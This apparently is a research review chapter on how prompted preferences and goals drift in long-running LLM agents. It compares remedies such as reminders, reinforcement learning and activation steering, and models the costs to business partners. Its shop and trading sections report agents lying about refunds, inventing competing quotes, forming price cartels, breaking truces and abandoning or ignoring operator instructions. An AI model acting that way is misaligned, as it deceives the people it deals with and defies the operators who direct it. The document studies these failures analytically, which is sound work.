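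Chang and colleagues conclude that repeating a system prompt is not a viable remedy, but their experiment does not support this for prompts that state a social preference. The only disposition in the repeated text was "competitive", so reminding the model of it ten times in a game may have done what a reminder is meant to do. They analysed changes only in the default player. The benevolent player would have been more informative because its prompt did contain a social preference. It is also unclear from the paper whether the other two players received reminders. If the malicious player did, some of the harm could come from facing a more determined opponent.

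The success of the trait statements is also less certain than it looks. The statements came from the same questionnaires the researchers used to measure the traits. A model that has just read that it believes in treating people kindly is likely to say so when asked, whatever it does in the game. The paper doesn't report how often the players cooperated, and Abels and colleagues' results show that a model's answers and its moves can point to different preferences.

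### The wording and timing of reminders

A second study, *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, found that reminders do help. It compared five kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models played students with strong or moderate signs of ADHD, telling a friend about their school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four judge models scored the latest stretch of conversation for signs of ADHD on a scale from 0 to 54, without seeing the persona.

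The researchers tested five versions of the reminder. In the first four, it was either the full persona description or two sentences telling the model to remember its persona and reflect it naturally, and it came either three times per conversation on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its first value. In the fifth, which they tested only with the score trigger, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour and wrote two to four sentences on what to correct.

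| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, when drift is detected | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, when drift is detected | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, when drift is detected | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

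All five slowed the decline, which the researchers measured from the second checkpoint on, but none stopped it. Sending a reminder only when the persona drifted past a threshold gave no reliable advantage over the fixed schedule. It also typically took four or five reminders instead of three, because the persona crossed the threshold so often.

Without reminders, the score fell by 2.39 points per checkpoint. It fell by 1.56 points with the full persona repeated on a fixed schedule and by 0.32 points with specific corrections. If the decline stayed linear, the score would take about 1.5 times as long to fall by the same amount with the scheduled persona and about 7.5 times as long with the corrections.

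A reminder's benefit seems to end soon after the model stops seeing it. The researchers inserted each reminder for a single reply and then removed it from the record. On the fixed schedule with the full persona, the average score rose by 0.8 points in intervals that contained a reminder and fell by 5.2 in intervals without one. The comparison is imperfect because the intervals without reminders include the steep fall at the start of the conversation, before any reminder was due. But it suggests that an operator who wants the effect to last has to keep reminding the model.

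The result for specific corrections is impressive but hard to interpret. The correcting model worked from scores on the same 18 questions that measured success, much as Chang and colleagues' trait statements came from their own questionnaires. The condition also combined several changes, including recent context, numerical targets and an extra model, so it isn't clear which mattered. The corrections targeted the student's own behaviour in the first four turns, not the assigned persona. If an agent never followed a fairness instruction, this kind of monitor would preserve its unfair starting behaviour.

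A specific correction might tell the crate buyer that its last three offers left the supplier $5 of a $40 gain and that it should offer a more equal split. Someone would first have to establish that the low offers were drift and not a response to late deliveries. The matched comparison could show whether the instruction had weakened. Without such a check, the monitor would also treat strategic adaptation as an error.

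### Why reminders help in one study and harm in another

The most likely reason is the content of the repeated text. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, the reminder described or pointed to the behaviour that the judges scored. Dongre and colleagues' reminders also matched what was measured, since they restated the customer's goal and reduced divergence from it. In Chang and colleagues' games, the repeated prompt called for competition, while the questionnaires measured kindness. Almost every default player had started out agreeable, so repetition may have strengthened the prompted competitiveness and weakened the model's default agreeableness.

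This explanation is plausible but untested, because the studies differ in other ways. The students talked to a friendly listener, while the game players faced competitors and sometimes a liar. The students' reminders disappeared after one reply, while the game study kept its reminders in the conversation history. Fading attention to the system prompt is an unlikely cause of the harm, although Chang and colleagues mention it as a cause of the drift. Their games ended at only about 1,200 to 1,850 tokens of context, and repeating the prompt just before each reply should have reversed any loss of attention.

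A small extension of the game study would show whether the prompt's content or the repetition itself caused the harm. It could repeat three prompts (the original, the original without the word "competitive", and the benevolent one) and record moves as well as answers. If the content caused the harm, cooperation should fall only with the original prompt, and repeating the benevolent prompt should raise it. If repetition itself makes a model more hostile, for example because it reads like a reprimand, cooperation should fall with all three.

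An operator faces the same problem on a smaller scale. The crate buyer's system prompt may tell it to be fair to suppliers and also to keep costs down. Repeating the whole prompt strengthens both goals and could leave the buyer less fair. Repeating only the line about fairness changes the balance the operator chose. Writing down how the two goals trade off, and repeating that, would be safer.

### Training a model to keep its persona

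Reminders also do not always prevent drift. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) generated conversations between two models, reminding the model at every step to stay in its role and regenerating replies when it forgot the role. Simulated patients with depression, for example, still tended to become cheerful after a few turns of therapy. This resembles reversion, since training for helpfulness tends to make models cheerful.

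The researchers therefore changed the model's weights. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely, and took the reward from a judge model. Their main measure, prompt-to-line consistency, is the share of the model's lines that fit its assigned persona:

consistency = (1/T) × sum over lines *t* of J(persona, line *t*)

T is the number of lines, and J is 1 if the judge finds that the line fits and 0 if not. A second measure counts a line as consistent only if it contradicts none of the same speaker's earlier lines. A third is whether the speaker answers questions about its persona the same way at that point in the conversation as at the start. The measures can disagree. Llama-3.1-8B, playing a partner in casual conversation, scored 0.99 on agreement with its own earlier lines but only 0.62 on agreement with its persona. An agent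 can therefore stay consistent with itself after it stops following its instructions, as a buyer that offers $65 every week would.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the first measure, using about 39,000 lines of dialogue. Consistency rose by 58.5% for casual conversation, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students. If these gains are relative to the averages measured before training, the scores rose from 0.62 to about 0.98, from 0.66 to about 0.90 and from 0.82 to about 0.99, respectively. Consistency also stayed high in the longer dialogues, which ran to 60 turns. The test conversations were new but used existing personas, so they provide little evidence about kinds of instructions that were not in the training data.

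The judge is a weak point because the model learns whatever it rewards. In one of the study's examples, the judge writes that all five of a student's lines fit the persona, yet the conversation scores only 0.4, apparently because three of the explanations end in "yes" and the scoring counted each as a contradiction. In another, the judge writes that a line contradicts the persona but answers "no", and the conversation scores 1.0. It is unclear how common such mistakes are. Human raters agreed with the judge about 90% of the time on this measure for students, and about 80% on average across tasks and measures.

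A social preference might be easier to reward than a personality, because offers and payoffs are numbers. Without needing a judge, a firm could reward the buyer whenever its offer gave the supplier the intended share of the gain. The forward-looking training described earlier also raised cooperation on long records, but it taught the model to reason in a way that favoured cooperation, not to follow whatever preference the prompt states.

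Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a persona as fixed and may penalise justified changes. It could, for example, penalise a simulated patient for recovering, or a buyer for lowering its offer to a supplier who has started cheating.

### Acting on the model's activations

A third group of remedies leaves the text and the weights alone and changes the model's activations at each step. Lu and colleagues, who found the direction that separates the default assistant from other roles, used it for a method they call activation capping. If *h* is the model's activation at some layer, *v* is the direction (taken here to have length 1) and τ is a minimum value, the method replaces *h* with:

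h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

The term h·v is the model's position along the direction *v*. Suppose the threshold τ is 10. If the position is 12, min(h·v − τ, 0) is 0 and the cap changes nothing. If the position falls to 7, the minimum is −3, so the cap adds 3*v* and brings the position back to 10. Unlike a constant push, the cap acts only when the position is below τ.

Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in a large sample of replies, about where the average default reply lies. They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. The cap reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a persona to extract harmful answers, without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability, including mathematics and following instructions. They also replayed a few conversations that had gone wrong, using the same user messages with the cap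 in place. The capped models stayed close to the default assistant, but so few replays are weak evidence about long interactions.

The bigger problem is that the cap holds a model near its default, so it could speed up the loss of a prompted preference instead of preventing it. In one replay, Qwen accepted the role of a broker of inside information but then steered the user towards legal alternatives. An agent told to bargain ruthlessly might soften in the same way. The effect on a buyer told to be fair would depend on whether the model's default is fair in that market, and the position along this direction doesn't measure that.

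A direction built from economic choices is closer to what an operator would need. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of dictator-game prompts that differed in one word, which made the model either a generous or a selfish decision-maker. On average it gave away 49.1% with the generous prompt, 22.1% with the selfish one and 46.4% with neither. The study then split the model's activations into a large set of simpler components, called features, that often match a recognisable idea. It kept the 2,048 features that differed most between the two prompts.

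They then tested whether these features cause the difference in giving. While the model read the generous prompt, they replaced the values of 328 features, those most active in tasks that need step-by-step reasoning, with their values under the selfish prompt. Average giving fell by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Replacing a similar number of features chosen at random from the unclassified remainder lowered it by 0.6 points. So the prompt works partly through features that researchers can identify, at least in this small model. Measuring those features at order 1 and order 200, with and without the instruction, might reveal a fading preference before the offers change.

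The researchers combined the features into a steering vector, a fixed change that they add to the activations while the model writes its answer. The vector also affected play in games it was not built from. Besides raising investment in the trust game, as described earlier, it raised contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game. It left the answers to three reasoning puzzles almost unchanged, so it doesn't simply raise every number the model writes.

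In the ultimatum game, steering in the generous direction also raised the minimum offer that responders demanded, whereas a pure altruist would accept anything. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, the vector seems to raise both the dislike of being ahead (β) and the dislike of being behind (α). It also moved dictators towards an even split, so it promotes equal division and may not suit an operator who wants an agent to give more than half.

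The reported effects are on single choices, not on long interactions with one partner. A longer record cannot dilute a vector of constant size as it can a system prompt, but it still affects everything else the model computes. After 80 rounds of mutual defection, adding the same vector might have little effect. An operator could also cap the altruism direction, correcting the model only when it becomes less altruistic than it was at the start. None of these studies tried that.

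### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Access required | Main cost | Longest test in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompt or trait statements | Prompt | A few sentences per step | 5 rounds of a game; 28 turns of conversation |
| Specific corrections | Prompt | Extra model calls to score and correct | 28 turns of conversation |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights | Training data, a reward and computing time | 60 turns of conversation |
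| Activation capping | Activations | Finding the direction and the minimum value | A few replayed conversations |
| Altruism steering | Activations | Finding the features and the right strength | Single choices |

None of these tests followed a prompted social preference over many rounds. The longest test used personas in conversation. The only one with repeated economic games lasted five rounds and did not analyse the players whose prompts stated a social preference. Like the last two remedies, boosting attention to the system prompt (covered earlier) requires access to the model's internals, so a firm that rents a closed model would depend on the developer to offer any of the three.

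Plain reminders take little extra compute. Repeating a 100-word prompt before each of 200 orders, and removing it afterwards, adds 100 words at a time to a context that grows to about 100,000 words. Keeping every copy would add 20,000 words by the end. Specific corrections take more compute because other models have to score the agent's behaviour and write the correction.

Every remedy also depends on someone specifying the preference correctly, because it preserves whatever preference it is given. Suppose late deliveries reduce the value of a crate to the firm from $100 to $70, while the supplier still spends $60 to make it. An equal split of the gain now means a price of $65. A buyer held at $80 would lose $10 on every crate, and the supplier would still earn $20 and have no reason to improve. "Pay suppliers $80" and "split the gain from each order equally" lead to the same offer on the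 first day, but only the second is still fair once deliveries are late.

Chang and colleagues' games give some reason to worry that trait statements can make an agent easier to exploit. The default player run by gpt-oss-120b won 41% of its games (counting ties) when the prompt was repeated, but only 20% when trait statements were added. The malicious player's share rose from 68% to 79%. With about 115 games in each condition, chance alone is unlikely to explain this. The default player's questionnaire scores were almost identical in the two conditions, so the reminders may have changed its play in a way that the questionnaires didn't measure. In the other three models, the default player won slightly more often with trait statements, so the statements don't always have this effect.

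A test of any remedy should therefore include a partner who deserves worse treatment. Suppose the instruction makes the buyer give suppliers half of the gain, while its default is 30%. These are invented offers at order 200:

| | Reliable supplier | Late supplier |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy, full reversion | $72 | $63 |
| Remedy preserves the equal split | $80 | $65 |
| Remedy preserves the price | $80 | $80 |

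A test with only the reliable supplier would rate the last two remedies as equally good. In a repeated game, Jung and colleagues' measure, the difference between an agent's cooperation with generous and with extortionate partners, would distinguish them. A good remedy would keep that difference close to its first-day size, and a drop towards zero would mean that the agent had stopped adjusting to its partner's behaviour.

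## Long-running economic agents and the cost of an unstable preference

Most simulations in which an agent trades for months give it a goal, such as making money, rather than a social preference. They are still useful because they show how well an agent keeps following an instruction under steady pressure and what happens when one agent takes over another's records.

### A fund manager under pressure

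Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in charge of a portfolio at a fictional fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent received a budget and a list of stocks. In one example quarter, analysts forecast growth of 8% to 11% for the heavy emitters and under 2% for the others, so the agent could not pursue both goals at once.

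For 30 quarters, messages pushed the agent towards the other goal. A pension fund might complain that the environmental mandate was hurting its retirees, or a news article might describe a rival that had dropped its own mandate and earned more. No message told the agent to change its goal, but once it began to do so, other news articles praised the new direction.

The researchers measured drift by comparing runs with and without the pressure:

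drift score = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

An agent that invests 80% in line with its goal without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. The researchers counted negative scores as zero and then averaged over 20 runs, so random variation alone would produce a small positive average.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A stronger prompt, which called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other completely, nearly eliminated the drift. Part of the improvement may have little to do with drift, though, because the runs without pressure always used the stronger prompt. An agent with the plainer prompt could get a high score just by taking its goal less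 literally from the first quarter.

The larger drift away from profit fits the idea that assistant models hold selfish instructions less firmly than generous ones. But the messages differed between the two cases, so the researchers could not tell whether the messages or the models' own leanings caused the difference. While designing the messages, they also noticed that appeals to the agent's helpfulness worked better than blunt demands. A supplier facing an agent told to bargain hard may therefore have more success describing its struggling workshop than insisting on a higher price.

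In a harder version, the prompt told the agent to pursue profits until the fund reached $5 billion and then switch to its real goal, low emissions. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters after it. The stronger wording was no longer enough to prevent drift in every model. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profits, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs.

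Agents were worse at selling the high-emission stocks they already held than at buying the right new ones, even though the prompt told them to sell. Similarly, if a firm changed the crate buyer's instruction from hard bargaining to fairness halfway through a relationship with a supplier, the buyer might offer a fair price on new orders but leave a harsh old contract in force.

Arike and colleagues also tested what causes drift. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the system prompt explains little of it. They also kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's turns with random strings. Drift grew with the number of such turns, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier turns. However, an agent that copies random strings can't place any orders, so it gets the maximum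 drift score whatever its goal is. The test is therefore clearer evidence of copying than of goal loss, and the researchers call it only suggestive.

### How a goal differs from a social preference

The fund manager's goal determines which stocks are right in every quarter, whatever anyone else does, so any departure from them is drift or error. A long relationship with a supplier is harder to score than this trading task because a lower offer can also be strategic adaptation.

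The strong wording also worked by telling the agent to ignore everything except one goal, and an operator can't do that with fairness. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, an instruction to care only about profit sets both inequality weights, α and β, to zero. An instruction to be fair has to keep β above 0.5 and still give the firm's own payoff some weight. The nearest equivalent to the strong wording is probably a formula, such as splitting the gain from each order equally. Strong wording may therefore work less well for a social preference than it did in the trading task.

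Unlike the persistence ratio, the drift score measures how far an agent's behavior is from what it does with the same goal and no pressure. Every agent had a goal, so the score can't show whether an agent that abandoned its goal was returning to its default or giving in to the messages.

### Taking over another agent's record

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the trading test with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. They kept GPT-4o-mini for comparison, and ran each experiment ten times. They also scored every quarter separately, which allows an agent to recover:

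drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (investment matching the goal − investment against it) / total budget

An agent that puts 70% of its budget into the right stocks and 30% into the wrong ones gets a drift score of 0.3. Over 30 quarters of pressure against a profit goal, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero.

The researchers then had the other models continue, for ten quarters, a 30-quarter record in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted away from profit. The system prompt still instructed them to maximise profits. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini adopted the drift and generally moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and in a harder test with a 32-quarter first phase and a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did. The first test used a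 single GPT-4o-mini record, so the effect might have been larger or smaller with another.

An agent may drift less when it continues from a good record, just as a bad record makes drift worse. Arike and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued records produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it ran on its own, although most of the individual differences were not statistically significant.

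If social preferences behave like goals here, a firm that upgrades the model behind its crate buyer in the middle of a relationship may find the new model behaving like the old one. The new model could pass every fairness test in an empty context and still offer $65 on order 201, because the old model had offered $65 on the previous fifty orders.

Menon and colleagues also had an agent pursue profits for 15 quarters, then rewrote its system prompt to call for low emissions and left its record unchanged. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept seeking profits, while the GPT and Gemini models and Claude with reasoning switched at once. A new persona did override earlier play in Ou and colleagues' trust games, but it came after the record, whereas Menon and colleagues' new instruction came before it. An operator who edits the top of a long context can't assume that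 the agent will act on the edit.

A simple obedience test, which put a contradictory goal in a user message straight after the system prompt, did not predict any of this well. Both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, yet it was among the models most prone to adopting drift. The Gemini models mostly followed the user's message, yet they resisted the ordinary pressure and switched reliably when the system prompt changed.

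A second setting comes closer to a social preference, because the instruction ranks one group's outcomes above another's. The agent managed the queue in an emergency room and had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and the agent received messages warning of deaths and bad publicity. Over 45 steps, all but two of the newer models mostly followed the instruction. When models inherited a record in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, only Qwen3-235B failed to recover in the pressure test.

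This is evidence against the idea that harsh instructions always fade in assistant models. The evidence is limited, because Menon and colleagues ran only five simulations per condition, and sorting a queue by insurance status is much simpler than pricing an order. They suggest that the task's simplicity may explain the better recovery.

### Agents that run shops

Shop simulations add the suppliers and customers that the trading task lacks. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a new one, reports that existing simulations judge agents mainly by their accumulated economic outcome. An agent could reach the same final balance by treating its suppliers fairly throughout, squeezing them throughout, or switching from one to the other.

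In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages, with only the last 30,000 tokens visible to the model. Most runs used about 25 million tokens. The agents became less active over time, and every model had runs that derailed. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if an order had arrived early, announced that the business was closing and then tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee. The failures were not clearly linked to when the context filled up. A real supplier would lose orders and receive strange emails, but because the agent was confused, not because it valued the supplier less.

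*Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month with instructions to make a profit. Staff talked the agent into giving them discount codes and sometimes free goods. After an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes. Anthropic reports that the agent was offering them again within days.

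That looks like reversion to an accommodating default, though other explanations also fit. The agent had announced the tougher policy itself, and the shop's full history did not fit in its context, so the announcement may no longer have been there. Customers also kept asking for discounts. The profit instruction may never have made the agent a firm seller, since Anthropic does not describe a period in which it reliably refused discounts.

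In a second phase, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, Anthropic added a chief executive agent to keep the shopkeeper disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But the chief executive tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Some of the generosity had moved from discounts to refunds and credits, so an operator who tracked only discounts would have overestimated how firm the agents had become. Anthropic suspects that training for helpfulness caused much of the leniency. Stronger prompts eventually curbed the unwise discounts, though by then customers had also begun to tire of asking.

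Other models have pursued profit with much less regard for customers. In the competitive version of Vending-Bench, several agents run rival vending machines and each tries to earn the most. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Opus 5 also invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with competing agents. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money with no clear penalty. These results don't show drift, because the agent's goal was to beat its rivals and totals over whole runs don't show whether it treated customers worse later in a run.

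Conduct also changes between model versions. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post by the benchmark's developer, Andon Labs, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. Of these and similar behaviours, Opus 4.8 showed only price-fixing, and less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that did not exist. A supplier could therefore be treated better after one update and worse after the next, even if the agent's preference did not drift between updates.

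### What an unstable buyer costs its supplier

How much a partner loses depends on how likely the agent is to stop cooperating and how long the relationship would otherwise last. The calculation below illustrates this roughly with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its rates are invented, because nobody has measured how often agents stop cooperating.

The supplier in this example cares only about its own points. The buyer cooperates until the supplier defects, then defects permanently. After each round, there is also a constant chance *h* that the buyer switches to permanent defection for no reason the supplier can see or influence. The supplier knows *h* but learns of the switch only when the buyer defects. As before, δ is the chance that another round follows.

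Let V be the value to the supplier of cooperating while the buyer still cooperates, and W the value once the buyer has turned. The supplier is caught out once and then defects as well, so:

W = S + δP/(1 − δ)

V = R + δ × [(1 − h)V + hW]

Solving the second line for V gives:

V = (R + δhW) / (1 − δ(1 − h))

If the supplier defects now instead, it earns the temptation payoff once and the punishment payoff in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is better as long as *h* is below 0.8 − 0.4/δ. This limit is about 0.36 when δ is 0.9 and about 0.13 when δ is 0.6. It is zero when δ is 0.5, which matches the earlier result that cooperation needs a δ of at least 0.5 even with a perfectly stable partner.

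| Chance that the buyer turns after a round | δ = 0.6 (2.5 rounds on average) | δ = 0.9 (10 rounds) | δ = 0.995 (200 rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5 | 30 | 600 |
| 1% | 7.4 | 28.3 | 333 |
| 5% | 7.1 | 23.5 | 236 |
| 20% | 6.1 | 16.5 | 209 |
| Supplier defects at once | 6.5 | 14 | 204 |

In a short relationship, instability can destroy cooperation. A supplier that expects 2.5 rounds does better to defect at once if the buyer has a 20% chance each round of starting to defect. In a long relationship, the supplier keeps cooperating but loses far more. A 1% chance each round removes about 44% of the relationship's value when 200 rounds are expected, compared with about 6% when ten are expected. An operator that checked only whether its suppliers were still cooperating would miss this loss. The operator's own firm loses too, because its agent earns 5 points in the round when it first defects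 and then 1 point a round instead of 3.

The supplier's belief about how likely the buyer is to turn matters as much as the true chance. Suppose δ is 0.6 and the buyer has a 5% chance of turning, but the supplier believes the chance is 15%. The supplier defects immediately and earns 6.5 points instead of the 7.1 it would have earned by cooperating. The buyer earns only 1.5. A reputation for instability can therefore harm even fairly stable agents.

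A constant *h* is the least realistic assumption. If an instruction fades gradually, the buyer may stop cooperating at a predictable point, as the crate buyer did at order 27 in the exponential decay example. A supplier that knew this would defect on order 26, because the buyer was about to stop cooperating. A buyer that expected this would defect earlier still, and cooperation could unravel as it does when both players know the last round. Cooperation is easier to sustain when the supplier can't predict when the buyer will stop. The calculation also assumes that the supplier can't replace the buyer. It would lose less if it could.

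Counting points per round also leaves out money that a partner commits early. Suppose the crate supplier buys a $2,000 machine because it expects to earn $20 on each of 200 orders. With the machine, a crate costs $60 to make. The buyer pays $80 for 26 orders and $65 for the other 174, so the supplier earns $520 plus $870, or $1,390, which is $610 less than the machine cost. The supplier still accepts $65 because each order is profitable on its own, but it loses money overall because it bought the machine trusting the buyer to keep paying $80. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

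### When a hard bargainer softens

In the opposite case, the firm tells its buyer to pay $65, and the buyer drifts up to $80. If nothing else changes, $15 per order moves from the firm to the supplier, and their combined gain remains $40. The firm might still gain overall if the higher price leads to better deliveries.

The result is similar in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players stuck in mutual defection earn 1 point each per round. If the agent starts cooperating unconditionally, both earn 3 points when its partner cooperates too, but a partner that keeps defecting earns 5 while the agent's firm earns 0. If the agent becomes willing to cooperate only with cooperators, the long record of defections may keep both sides defecting, so neither would benefit from the change.

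Partners who learn that an agent softens have a reason to stall. Suppose the buyer offers $65 for a one-off order, and the order has a 90% chance of still being available in the next round. Accepting now earns the supplier $5. If the buyer has a chance *s* of moving to $80 in the next round, waiting is worth 0.9 × (5 + 15*s*) dollars, which exceeds $5 when *s* is above about 3.7%. Even a small tendency to soften would let patient suppliers gain at the firm's expense, much as customers who kept asking did at the shop in *Project Vend*.

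Suppliers are also more likely to report one direction of drift than the other. A supplier whose price has fallen from $80 to $65 has good reason to complain, but one whose price has risen from $65 to $80 will probably say nothing, so the operator has to check for softening without relying on complaints.

### What a first-day test certifies

A test on the first day shows how one model version behaves with one system prompt and an empty record. This is useful because some agents never take up the assigned disposition. But an agent with a 1% chance of turning after each round would get through a 20-round test about four times out of five, and in the illustration above that 1% chance cost a long-term supplier almost half the value of the relationship. Menon and colleagues also found that even an agent that follows its system prompt well in a direct conflict may abandon it after inheriting a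 bad record.

Long runs give better assurance, but an operator needs many of them. If 29 simulated relationships of 200 orders all end with the buyer still fair, the operator can be 95% confident that at least 90% of such relationships would end that way. With a lower success rate, 29 clean runs would happen less than 5% of the time. This holds whether the chance of turning unfair stays constant or grows during a relationship, as long as the simulated suppliers resemble the real ones. A typical Vending-Bench run used 25 million tokens, so 29 runs of that size would take more than 700 million. The later version of the benchmark simulates a full year and averages its headline score over five runs per model, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by the AI research group Epoch AI. At the same 95% confidence, five clean runs would rule out only failure rates above about 45%.

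Running the matched comparison at several points in a few long records takes less compute than full runs, but it can't show the spirals that develop when the agent's offers shape what the supplier does next. An operator could therefore use it for routine checks and save full runs for the version it plans to deploy.

Some events call for a new test whatever the schedule:

| Event | Why the earlier test may no longer apply | What to run |
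|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | Andon Labs found different conduct from one release to the next | The first-day test on the new version |
| A different model takes over the record | Several models in Menon and colleagues' test adopted the drift in it | The next order on the old record, with and without the instruction |
| The operator rewrites the system prompt | Two models carried on with the old goal | The next order on the old record, under the old and the new prompt |
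| A summary replaces the full record | The summary may omit or reword past dealings | The same order on the full record and on the summary |
| The partner's conduct changes sharply | A lower offer could be drift or a reasonable response | The matched comparison, and the same order from a reliable partner |

If the new prompt has no effect while the old record is in context, the firm can start a fresh context and give the agent a plain list of past deliveries and prices. The agent would then no longer see its old offers as it wrote them, though it could still copy the prices in the list.

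### What to tell partners

Partners need to know when an agent's memory has been cleared. Suppose the crate supplier rushed an order in March because the buyer promised it a better price in April, but the operator reset the buyer's context in between. When the buyer makes its April offer without the better price, the supplier sees a broken promise. If it retaliates, the buyer's new record begins with a hostile supplier, and both sides are worse off because of a misunderstanding. A short notice that the agent has restarted, with a list of the commitments that carried over, would let the supplier point out the missing promise before it responds to the offer.

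If the operator announces resets in advance, a supplier can deliver late on Thursday without consequences, knowing that the buyer will forget everything on Friday. In the prisoner's dilemma, the supplier would earn 5 points instead of 3 by defecting just before every reset. The operator can prevent this by keeping a log of deliveries outside the agent's context, loading it after each reset, and telling suppliers that it does so.

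The supplier should also be told when a different model will take over making the offers, whether that model has the old record, and which terms it must honour. The supplier can then ask the new agent to confirm the price before making plans that depend on it. For a supplier deciding whether to buy a $2,000 machine, though, even a good test result protects it less than a contract that fixes how the two firms will split the gain over all 200 orders.
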